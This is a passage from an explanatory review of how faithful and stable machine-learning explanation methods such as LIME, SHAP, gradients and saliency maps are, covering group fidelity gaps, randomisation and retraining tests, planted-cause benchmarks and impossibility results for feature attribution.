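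The other rows make this gap harder to interpret. Two models that usually answer correctly will both favour yes on one group of questions and no on the other, which produces a high correlation even if their confidence within each group differs. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap nearly disappears, and where both models are right it reverses. Restricting the comparison to such questions also narrows the range of outputs, which tends to lower their correlation. The results therefore show that one score can't be used in place of the other, but not that models' answers generally agree more than their reasons do.

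One model may also predict another well on some questions and poorly on the rest. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open-weight model, to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words. On the other questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

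### What an average can hide

A surrogate that is faithful on average can be much less faithful for some groups of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured the fidelity of four explanation methods separately by sex or race, using data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending.

The largest fidelity gaps were in the bar exam data, which had five racial groups. When LIME explained a neural network, its fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity was 21.4 percentage points below its average. The gap was 13.5 points for a global surrogate made of additive curves and 11.5 points for a decision tree. On the intensive care and reoffending data, the gaps for neural networks were at most 1.2 points with all three methods. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest.

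These gaps matter when someone uses a surrogate to judge whether a network treats groups equally. Balagopalan and colleagues measure equal treatment by the difference between two groups' shares of positive decisions. They prove that this difference changes between the network and the surrogate by exactly the difference between the surrogate's average errors in the two groups. An error is positive when the surrogate makes a positive decision and the network doesn't, and negative in the reverse case.

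Suppose a network approves 60% of applicants in group P and 50% in group Q. A surrogate copies all its decisions, except that it rejects 5% of group P whom the network approves and approves 5% of group Q whom the network rejects. Its fidelity is 95% in both groups, yet it approves 55% of each, so the network's ten-point gap disappears. Reporting fidelity for each group would not reveal this, so the report also has to give the direction of the errors.

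Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the fidelity gaps by giving more weight to the examples that LIME's surrogate got wrong. This helped on three of the four data sets when the model was a neural network. Balancing the number of people from each group when fitting decision trees did not consistently help. LIME and SHAP had larger gaps when they used fewer features, so shortening an explanation can reduce its fidelity more for some groups than for others.

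An average can also hide the part of a network that makes it useful. Eshbaugh calls the R² of a network's best linear surrogate its linearity score. The insurance network described earlier scored 0.92, so the surrogate missed 8% of the variation in the network's output. But the network explained only 9 percentage points more of the variation in actual costs than an ordinary linear model did, so the missing 8% was large enough to contain most of what the network had learned beyond a straight-line relationship. Reading the surrogate would therefore have been a poor way to find out why the network predicted costs so well.

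A network's linearity score can barely change even when its predictions get much worse. Eshbaugh trained the house-price network on the middle range of incomes. Its linearity score was about 0.65 both there and among the richest tenth, but its typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93. The surrogate's error rose only from 0.72 to 0.84, so it was less accurate than the network in the middle range but more accurate among the richest tenth.

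## Why can a local explanation change when the prediction does not?

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of SHAP on the same neural network and the same rejected loan application, taken from German credit data. The first run gave the amount of credit, the existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the main reasons for the rejection. The second gave savings, the checking account and credit history. The decision was the same both times, but the applicant would have drawn different conclusions about what to change.

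A local explanation can change while the prediction stays the same for four reasons: the method draws different random samples, the input changes slightly, the user chooses a different neighbourhood or baseline, or the user switches to another method. Random sampling causes estimation error, which more samples can reduce. The other three change what the explanation describes, so two different explanations can both be correct.

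### Random sampling

LIME generates new altered copies of the input each time it runs, which is why *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls it unstable by design. For example, network A computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and we want to explain its output at (1, 1). If a run generates (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0) but not (0, 1), the rule "output x2" fits all three copies, so x1 gets a score of 0. If a run misses (1, 0) instead, the rule "output x1" fits, and x2 gets a score of 0. With two features, a few dozen copies will very probably include all four combinations. But 30 features have over a billion combinations, and LIME usually generates a few thousand copies.

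*Meaningful Insights* (Visani, 2023), a thesis on explaining credit scores, proposes two indices of how much LIME's explanations vary between runs. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of listed features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index compares the features' weights. For each feature, it calculates the share of pairs of runs whose 95% confidence intervals for the weight overlap, then averages these shares over the features.

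Visani ran LIME ten times on one borrower, using a model that was an ensemble of decision trees, and listed seven features each time. With one group of settings, the stability index was 89% for the choice of features and 93% for their weights. With a narrower neighbourhood and a much weaker penalty on large weights, the indices fell to 14% and 57%, so two runs shared only one of the seven features on average.

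SHAP varies too, because it fills in absent features from a sample of other people's data. Hwang and colleagues drew five samples of 100 people and used each one to explain every prediction. For a neural network trained on a large credit data set, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. The German credit example is extreme, since the usual top feature kept its place in about 96% to 97% of runs on that data.

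The feature scores barely changed between runs, but a tiny shift can reorder features with nearly equal scores, and people mostly read the order. A confident prediction does not guarantee a stable ranking either. On the large credit data set, some models' rankings varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how far down a feature ranking the order is reliable. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs and checked how much the features' scores overlapped. For random forests on four data sets, SHAP's ranking was reliable at least as far down as LIME's for 74% to 100% of inputs, while LIME's was reliable at least as far down as SHAP's for at most 36%. SHAP may have looked less stable in the credit study because Hwang and colleagues drew new background data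 for each run. Conti and colleagues did not test neural networks.

Longer inputs seem to make LIME less stable. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) used Visani's first index to measure LIME's stability on models that predict from sequences of events. The correlation between average sequence length and stability was about −0.66 for a neural network, but only −0.16 for an ensemble of trees.

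### The neighbourhood and the baseline

Even without sampling error, LIME's scores depend on how much weight it gives to distant copies. For network A at (1, 1), suppose LIME uses all four binary inputs, with a weight of w on (0, 0) and 1 on each of the others. Least squares then gives each of the two features a score of (1 + w)/(1 + 3w).

| Weight on (0, 0) | Score of each input | Surrogate at (1, 1), where A gives 1 | Surrogate at (0, 0), where A gives 0 |
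|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.92 | −0.77 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The scores double from the top row to the bottom, although the network and its prediction stay the same. With equal weights, each score is 0.5, the average effect of an input over all four cases. When (0, 0) has no weight, the surrogate fits the other three cases exactly, and each score is 1, the effect of removing one input from (1, 1). LIME's own weighting also reduces the weights on (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the scores still rise from 0.5 towards 1 as the neighbourhood narrows.

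For tabular data, LIME by default sets the width of the neighbourhood to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, whatever the input. Visani argues that the width should depend on how irregular the model is near each input. A narrow neighbourhood usually improves the surrogate's fit, but fewer copies then have more than negligible weight, so the scores vary more between runs. In Visani's method, OptiLIME, the user sets a minimum R² and the algorithm searches for the widest neighbourhood that achieves it. In two medical examples, each search took a little over two minutes.

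The way LIME generates the copies also matters. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene ran LIME 30 times per setting on models that detect network attacks, drawing the copies from five different probability distributions. They measured the overlap between top-ten feature lists as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. With a decision tree as the surrogate, the average overlap ranged from 0.71 to 0.99, depending on the distribution and the model. They tested only three inputs, and none of the models was a neural network.

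Changing the baseline has a similar effect, as it did with network A's integrated gradients. In SHAP, the background data serve as the baseline, so an applicant's scores depend on who is in those data.

### A small change to the input

Network B, which returns the smaller of its two inputs, outputs 0.80 at both (0.80, 0.81) and (0.81, 0.80). Its gradient is (1, 0) at (0.80, 0.81) and (0, 1) at (0.81, 0.80). With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients also assign all the credit to x1 at the first point and to x2 at the second, while the Shapley values are 0.40 for each input at both points.

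Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this sensitivity with a ratio:

L(x) = maximum over x′ near x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of scores for input x, and the double bars denote distance. The ratio is 100 for the gradients of network B at the two points above.

In one study, researchers tested seven explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients, by searching for the nearby input that changed each explanation most. On handwritten digits, small changes to the image significantly affected the explanations from all seven methods, and LIME's most. In a photo of a bull mastiff, an almost invisible change moved the network's probability for that breed from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient heatmap looked very different.

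These are worst cases, so they don't show how much an explanation usually changes. For LIME, some of the measured change may come from resampling, and the ratio doesn't separate this from the effect of the new input. But later work supports the finding that LIME and SHAP are less robust than gradient-based methods. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found much lower robustness scores for LIME and SHAP than for DeepLIFT on the same neural network, and left both out of its main analysis.

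Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) also tested random changes in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took 512 photos that a network had classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on the usual scale of 256 levels. The network's predictions stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels scored as most important remained in the top 1,000. This was true for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The broad shape of the heatmaps changed much less, so random noise makes individual pixels less reliable than whole regions.

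The cause is the curvature of the network's function. For a small change δ to the input,

change in output ≈ gradient · δ

change in gradient ≈ H · δ

where H, the Hessian, is a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each input changes. The gradient can be small where the Hessian is large. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01. Moving x from 0 to 0.00314 raises the output by only 0.00314, but the slope goes from 11 to −9.

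A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and its gradient can jump where two pieces meet, as it does in network B when x1 equals x2. Large networks have many such places. Ghorbani and colleagues also argue that tiny changes to many pixels can together change the gradient a lot. Consistent with this, they found that explanations were more robust for a set of much smaller images, although they used a different network for those.

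Smoother functions should therefore have steadier explanations. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for several methods, including SHAP, in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*. The more likely the network's output is to change only slightly between nearby inputs, the stronger the guarantee that the explanations of those inputs' predictions will be similar.

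### The choice of method

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the scores from different methods were not directly comparable, so they looked at the top features, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

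The researchers then compared six methods on tabular data, text and images. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random sampling can explain little of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those facts in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

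On the tabular data, plain gradients matched SmoothGrad, and gradient × input matched integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. We should expect this split, because plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure rates of change, while the other two measure contributions. On images, the rank correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP was 0.90 when both scored the same large patches. It was 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

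In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the altered inputs and the meaning of "absent". They recommend that researchers report these choices along with the scores.

In practice, people often choose between explanations for poor reasons. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations from different methods. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and about a third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules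 of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity.

Explanation methods with similar fidelity may still give different explanations. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on networks that plan vehicle routes. For each method, altering the item it scored highest changed the network's decision about half the time, and the rates differed by at most 0.02. Yet the three methods highlighted different kinds of features.

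The choice of method can also affect which network seems to have the most stable explanations. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared heatmaps of the same chest X-rays at two stages of each network's training, using only images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table gives the overlap between the two highlighted regions, where 1 means identical.

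| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The top-ranked network depends on the heatmap method. It is InceptionV3 with one method and DenseNet201 with the other, though ResNet50V2 ranks last with both. The networks also changed between the two stages of this test, so some of the change in the heatmaps may reflect real changes in what the networks relied on.

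People can also deliberately mislead perturbation-based methods such as LIME and SHAP, as earlier research cited by Krishna and colleagues has shown.

### Making explanations steadier

The simplest way to reduce sampling noise is to take more samples. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it requires four times as many. S-LIME, a variant of LIME, keeps adding samples until a statistical test indicates that the explanation is stable. Sampling can be slow. One SHAP run over 9,000 borrowers took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

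Another approach is to report the spread between runs. *RoSHAP* (2026) treats each score as a distribution, estimates it by repeating the analysis on resampled data, and gives the highest ranks to features with consistently strong scores. This helps separate them from features that came top by chance, but it takes more computation than a single run.

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which makes them less sensitive to small changes in the input. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, network B's scores at (0.80, 0.81) change from (1, 0) to about (0.53, 0.47), and its scores at (0.81, 0.80) change from (0, 1) to about (0.47, 0.53). Moving between these two inputs then changes each score by about 0.06 instead of 1. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast such averaged scores can change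 between nearby inputs, and doubling the standard deviation of the noise halves that limit. But the averaged scores describe a wider area around the input, so they no longer give the effect of a very small change.

Disagreement between methods is harder to remove. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that explanation methods agree more, and developers can set how much disagreement remains. This changes the network, so it can't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

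### Stable but wrong, unstable but right

A method that gave every feature the same score for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. Hwang and colleagues found a less obvious problem when they replaced SHAP's randomly drawn background data with a small set of cluster centres. The explanations varied much less between runs. But for a decision tree, the top three features differed from those computed with all the data by more than a set threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random background samples. Using cluster centres had changed what SHAP was estimating, and rerunning it would not have revealed this.

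*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested methods on simple models, logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose correct explanations the researchers could work out. LIME's explanations were the least robust of the three methods compared, but the closest to the correct ones. This is a good reason not to choose a method by its robustness alone, although LIME may not do as well on deep networks.

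Unstable scores can also be accurate. Network B's output depends only on x1 at (0.80, 0.81) and only on x2 at (0.81, 0.80), so its gradients correctly switch from one input to the other. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say of their heatmaps that the gradient correctly measures sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that the fragility lies in the network. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also attributes some of the variation between reworded prompts to real changes in what the output depended on.

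Correlated features limit how stable explanations can be when developers retrain a network. If x1 and x2 carry the same information, one training run may produce a network that relies on x1, and another may produce one that relies on x2. A faithful ranking of the features has to differ between the two networks, even if their predictions are the same. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. This result concerns different versions of a model, so it doesn't rule out stable explanations of one fixed network.

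Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a network may need to see every pixel that affected the output, including background noise that matters in one photo and not in the next. Someone using the network to learn about the subject it models should look for features that the network relies on consistently. For that purpose, they argue, an explanation may need to be more stable than the network itself.

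## Do attributions reflect what the network has learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some explanation methods produced heatmaps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network. For example, if a network labels a photo "bird", a heatmap that traces the bird's outline looks like a good explanation, but an edge detector can trace much the same outline.

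Looking at a heatmap is a poor way to find out whether it depends on what the network learned, so researchers use three main tests. They randomise the network's weights and check whether the attribution scores change, remove the features with the highest scores and check whether performance falls, or plant a known cause in the data and check whether the attribution method identifies it.

### Randomising the weights

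Everything a network learns in training is stored in its weights. If a heatmap stays the same when the weights are random, it can't depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues took trained image networks and replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, then the weights of the layer below, and so on down to the input. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the others trained.

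A second test uses a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it gets over 95% of those labels right. This network has only memorised arbitrary labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same heatmaps for it as for a network trained on the correct labels, those heatmaps can't explain how images relate to their correct labels.

| Method | How it computes the heatmap | Did the heatmap change? |
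|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change in each pixel | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their effect on the output | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, but with negative values set to 0 at each ReLU | Hardly |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Hardly |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Gradient (or an average of gradients) multiplied by the input | The signs did, but the outline remained |

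The result in the last row occurs because these methods give a black pixel a score of 0 whatever the weights are. The shape of a handwritten digit therefore stands out from its black background even when the weights are random.

Plain gradients can trace edges too. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Suppose a row of six pixels has brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1, 1, and an untrained filter with weights −2 and 1 slides along it, followed by a ReLU at each position. The network's output is the sum of the results. The filter gives −0.2 in the dark part and −1 in the bright part, so the ReLUs there output 0. It gives a positive number, 0.6, only where dark meets bright. The gradient is therefore −2 for the third pixel, 1 for the fourth and 0 for the rest. A heatmap of these values marks the edge exactly, although the network has learned nothing.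 Adebayo and colleagues show that in a one-layer network like this, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge.

### Can the randomisation test be wrong?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result of comparing heatmaps from trained and untrained networks depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct heatmap for a trained network may look like the heatmap for an untrained one. They designed tasks in which only part of the image determines the answer. In one, each image joined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photos for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so the method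 does respond to the network's weights on at least some tasks.

The way researchers compare heatmaps also affects the test's result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that random noise scores close to the best possible on a common similarity measure, because two unrelated noise patterns are barely similar. Plain gradients look rather like noise, which helps them pass. Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make it affect the output, and a correct heatmap should leave the lake unmarked both before and after randomisation.

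Binder and colleagues developed these arguments to explain a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do badly in the weight randomisation test, but they did much better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients when the researchers covered patches of the image with a blurred copy. Several of these researchers helped to develop LRP, but their argument about noise holds regardless.

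The result can still depend on the choice of similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared a vision transformer's heatmaps before and after randomising the network. Their cosine similarity was 0.963 out of 1, which suggests a failed test, but the highest-scoring tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a similar split for the SplitLRP method after randomising a network's last three layers, with two measures at about 1 and a third at about 0.5.

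Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient, which seems right if the comparison is fair. Passing shows only that the scores depend on the weights in some way, and a meaningless function of the weights would also pass.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) extended randomisation from heatmaps to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into a larger set of features that people hope to understand. Trained and random transformers scored similarly on a common measure of how well a language model can describe those features, so a high score is weak evidence that the features reflect anything the network learned.

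### Removing the highest-ranked features

If an attribution is right, deleting the pixels it scores highest should hurt the network's performance. But an image with 90% of its pixels greyed out is unlike the images the network was trained on, and the network may fail on it even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Replacing a random 90% of pixels with the average colour cut a network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the drop had come from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

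Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore includes retraining:

1. Train a network and use the attribution method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on altered test images.
4. Compare the result with networks trained on images that lost the same share of pixels at random.

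A good ranking puts the useful pixels first, so removing pixels in that order should lower accuracy more than removing them at random. The table gives accuracy after removing 90% of pixels from three sets of photos.

| Pixels removed first | ImageNet | Food | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random pixels | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Highest by edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
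| Highest by gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Highest by integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Highest by guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| Highest by VarGrad | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random choice. VarGrad did far better. It computes the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image and scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies. SmoothGrad, which averages these gradients instead, did very badly, with the new networks still recognising 83.1% of the food photos.

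These results may reflect the shape of the heatmaps as much as their accuracy. VarGrad tends to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods remove scattered pixels, which a new network can probably infer from neighbouring pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's heatmaps raised its ROAR performance to about the level of the best methods tested. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, such as a bird-shaped hole where a bird was removed.

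A more fundamental problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the scores. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, and a network uses only x1. A correct attribution gives x1 all the credit. But if we delete x1 and retrain, the new network can use x2 and be just as accurate, so the attribution looks wrong. A sharp fall in accuracy is good evidence that a ranking found useful features, but the lack of a fall is weaker evidence against the ranking, since other features may carry the same information.

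Many researchers still skip retraining because it takes a lot of computation. Without it, which attribution method scores best can depend on what replaces the removed features, as Han and colleagues found and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) confirms. Another solution is to include inputs with missing features in the model's original training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts masking a word as a valid test only if the model was trained on masked text.

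### Planting a known cause

Randomisation and removal tests do not show what the correct scores should be. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, built data sets for which they largely knew where the scores should fall. They took photos of two similar bird species, gave each photo a random label, and altered only the photos with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. The bird no longer predicted the label, so any network with high accuracy had to be relying on the alteration. Nearly all of a correct attribution should therefore fall in the region where the alteration can appear.

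Randomising the labels is essential. An earlier test put dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the animal, and treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could recognise them from either the background or the animal alone, so nobody could tell which it was using.

They trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. Seventy networks reached over 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods tested on them consistently gave the altered region close to 100% of the score. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that random scores would have given.

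The methods were often better at detecting a watermark than its absence. A network can make a negative prediction because a corner is empty, but a heatmap that leaves the corner blank does not show this reason. SHAP also found obvious watermarks more easily than faint ones, although people need the most help with faint ones.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews, using a network with attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, which is possible only by using these words. Yet they received just 8.6% of the attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the text, so the attention weights were almost useless as an explanation here.

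Other planted tests use different kinds of known answer. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) trained pairs of networks for which a feature should matter more to one network than to the other. They found that some methods were more likely than others to give unimportant features high scores. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic settings, which give more control but look less like real data.

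An attribution method that misses a planted watermark is hard to trust to find an unknown fault, and even a method that finds the watermark may miss something subtler or a combination of features. Zhou and colleagues recommend training a network that must use a known feature, and checking that the planned method finds it, before explaining a real network.

### Why a score may not predict the effect of a change

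A rejected applicant might take a positive score for income to mean that earning more would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods, this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
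- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone. The network itself doesn't have to be linear.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models includes ones that behave the same way inside the neighbourhood but vary freely outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

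For example, if a network has a single feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the feature's score to be the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

All three networks get a score of 1, but raising the input slightly raises the first network's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's. The score depends on how the function changes between the baseline and the input, while the question is about how it behaves near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some network in the class has that behaviour and gets that score. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many features.

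Now suppose someone uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. For any rule they choose,

worst-case accuracy on rising networks + worst-case accuracy on falling networks ≤ 1

No rule based on the score alone can guarantee better results than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 + 0.5. The same limit applies to telling whether a feature matters at all near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patient survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores.

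This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method did about as well as guessing. These results suggest that the problem the theorem describes also occurs in practice, though scores for larger image regions might do better.

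Some weaker claims about attributions still hold. Complete scores correctly divide up the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, but they don't necessarily predict the effect of small changes. If the model is known to be linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour. The gradient, where it exists, correctly shows the effect of a small enough change.

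People can also skip attribution and run the network on changed inputs. Suppose the output can never change by more than the inputs do, and we want at least a 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change can move the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five runs are enough for one feature, but ten features changed together take roughly 20,000. Direct testing therefore works very well for narrow questions, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

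### Results for transformers in 2025 and 2026

Current benchmarks for language models mostly mask or restore words and measure the effect on the answer. Some methods do clearly better than others on a given test. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared its method with gradients, integrated gradients, attention weights and others on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Its method did best on factual recall, reading comprehension and film reviews. All the other methods did much worse on the reviews, where the opinion is spread over many words rather than one or two.

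*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 real failures of language models on tasks such as instruction following, coding and mathematics. Two versions of LRP adapted to transformers performed about equally well, and a gradient-based method was less faithful. For instance, when a model had broken an instruction not to use commas, the LRP versions put more weight on words like "not allowed" and "commas".

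Attribution methods still have no agreed ranking. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) fixes the expected share of the text that the test keeps, because a method can otherwise gain an advantage if its scores cause the test to keep more. Even with this control, some methods were best at finding a few words that were enough for the answer (sufficiency), and others at finding all the words whose removal would damage it (comprehensiveness).

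*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested heatmaps for a vision transformer on 2,000 photos by starting from a blank image and adding pixels in order of their scores. The network's confidence, averaged over the whole process on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20 higher than with a random order, so the heatmaps contained information about what the network used.

Tests with planted shortcuts give more encouraging results when the question is only how much a prediction relied on the image or the text. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measured this for classifiers that receive both together. Planting a marker in images of digits raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. The method looked for unusual shares and flagged every prediction that relied on an image shortcut and 73.8% of those that relied on a text shortcut, with no false alarms. Each group had at most 15 inputs, so the true error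 rates could be quite different.

Attribution scores have been less faithful for a transformer's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the language model GPT-2, then changed the features and measured the effect on the output. With a linear classifier, the rank correlation between SHAP's scores and the measured effects was 0.24 for size and 0.03 for direction. With a non-linear classifier, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. The test may account for part of the mismatch, because the scores described one position in the text while the changes applied to every position.

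## Why do people accept explanations that are not faithful?

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by randomising the network's weights or planting a watermark in its training data, but these tests require access to the network. A rejected loan applicant usually sees only the decision and an explanation of it. They can compare the explanation with what they know about loans and the reasons they would expect, but not with the computation that produced the decision. Readers who call an explanation convincing are judging its plausibility, even if they believe they are judging its faithfulness.

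### How ratings select for plausibility

Suppose a lending model makes 60% of its rejections because of the applicant's income and 40% because of their postcode. One explanation method always gives the true reason, and another always gives income. People who find income a plausible reason and postcode a strange one will approve of 60% of the first method's explanations and 100% of the second's. Researchers who choose between the methods by these ratings will pick the second, which gives the wrong reason for 40% of the rejections.

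People are less likely to approve of a faithful explanation when it exposes a fault in the model, which is when an auditor most needs it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a classifier that recognised horses by a text tag in the corner of the photo. The heatmap that revealed this would have looked like a poor explanation to anyone who expected it to highlight the horse.

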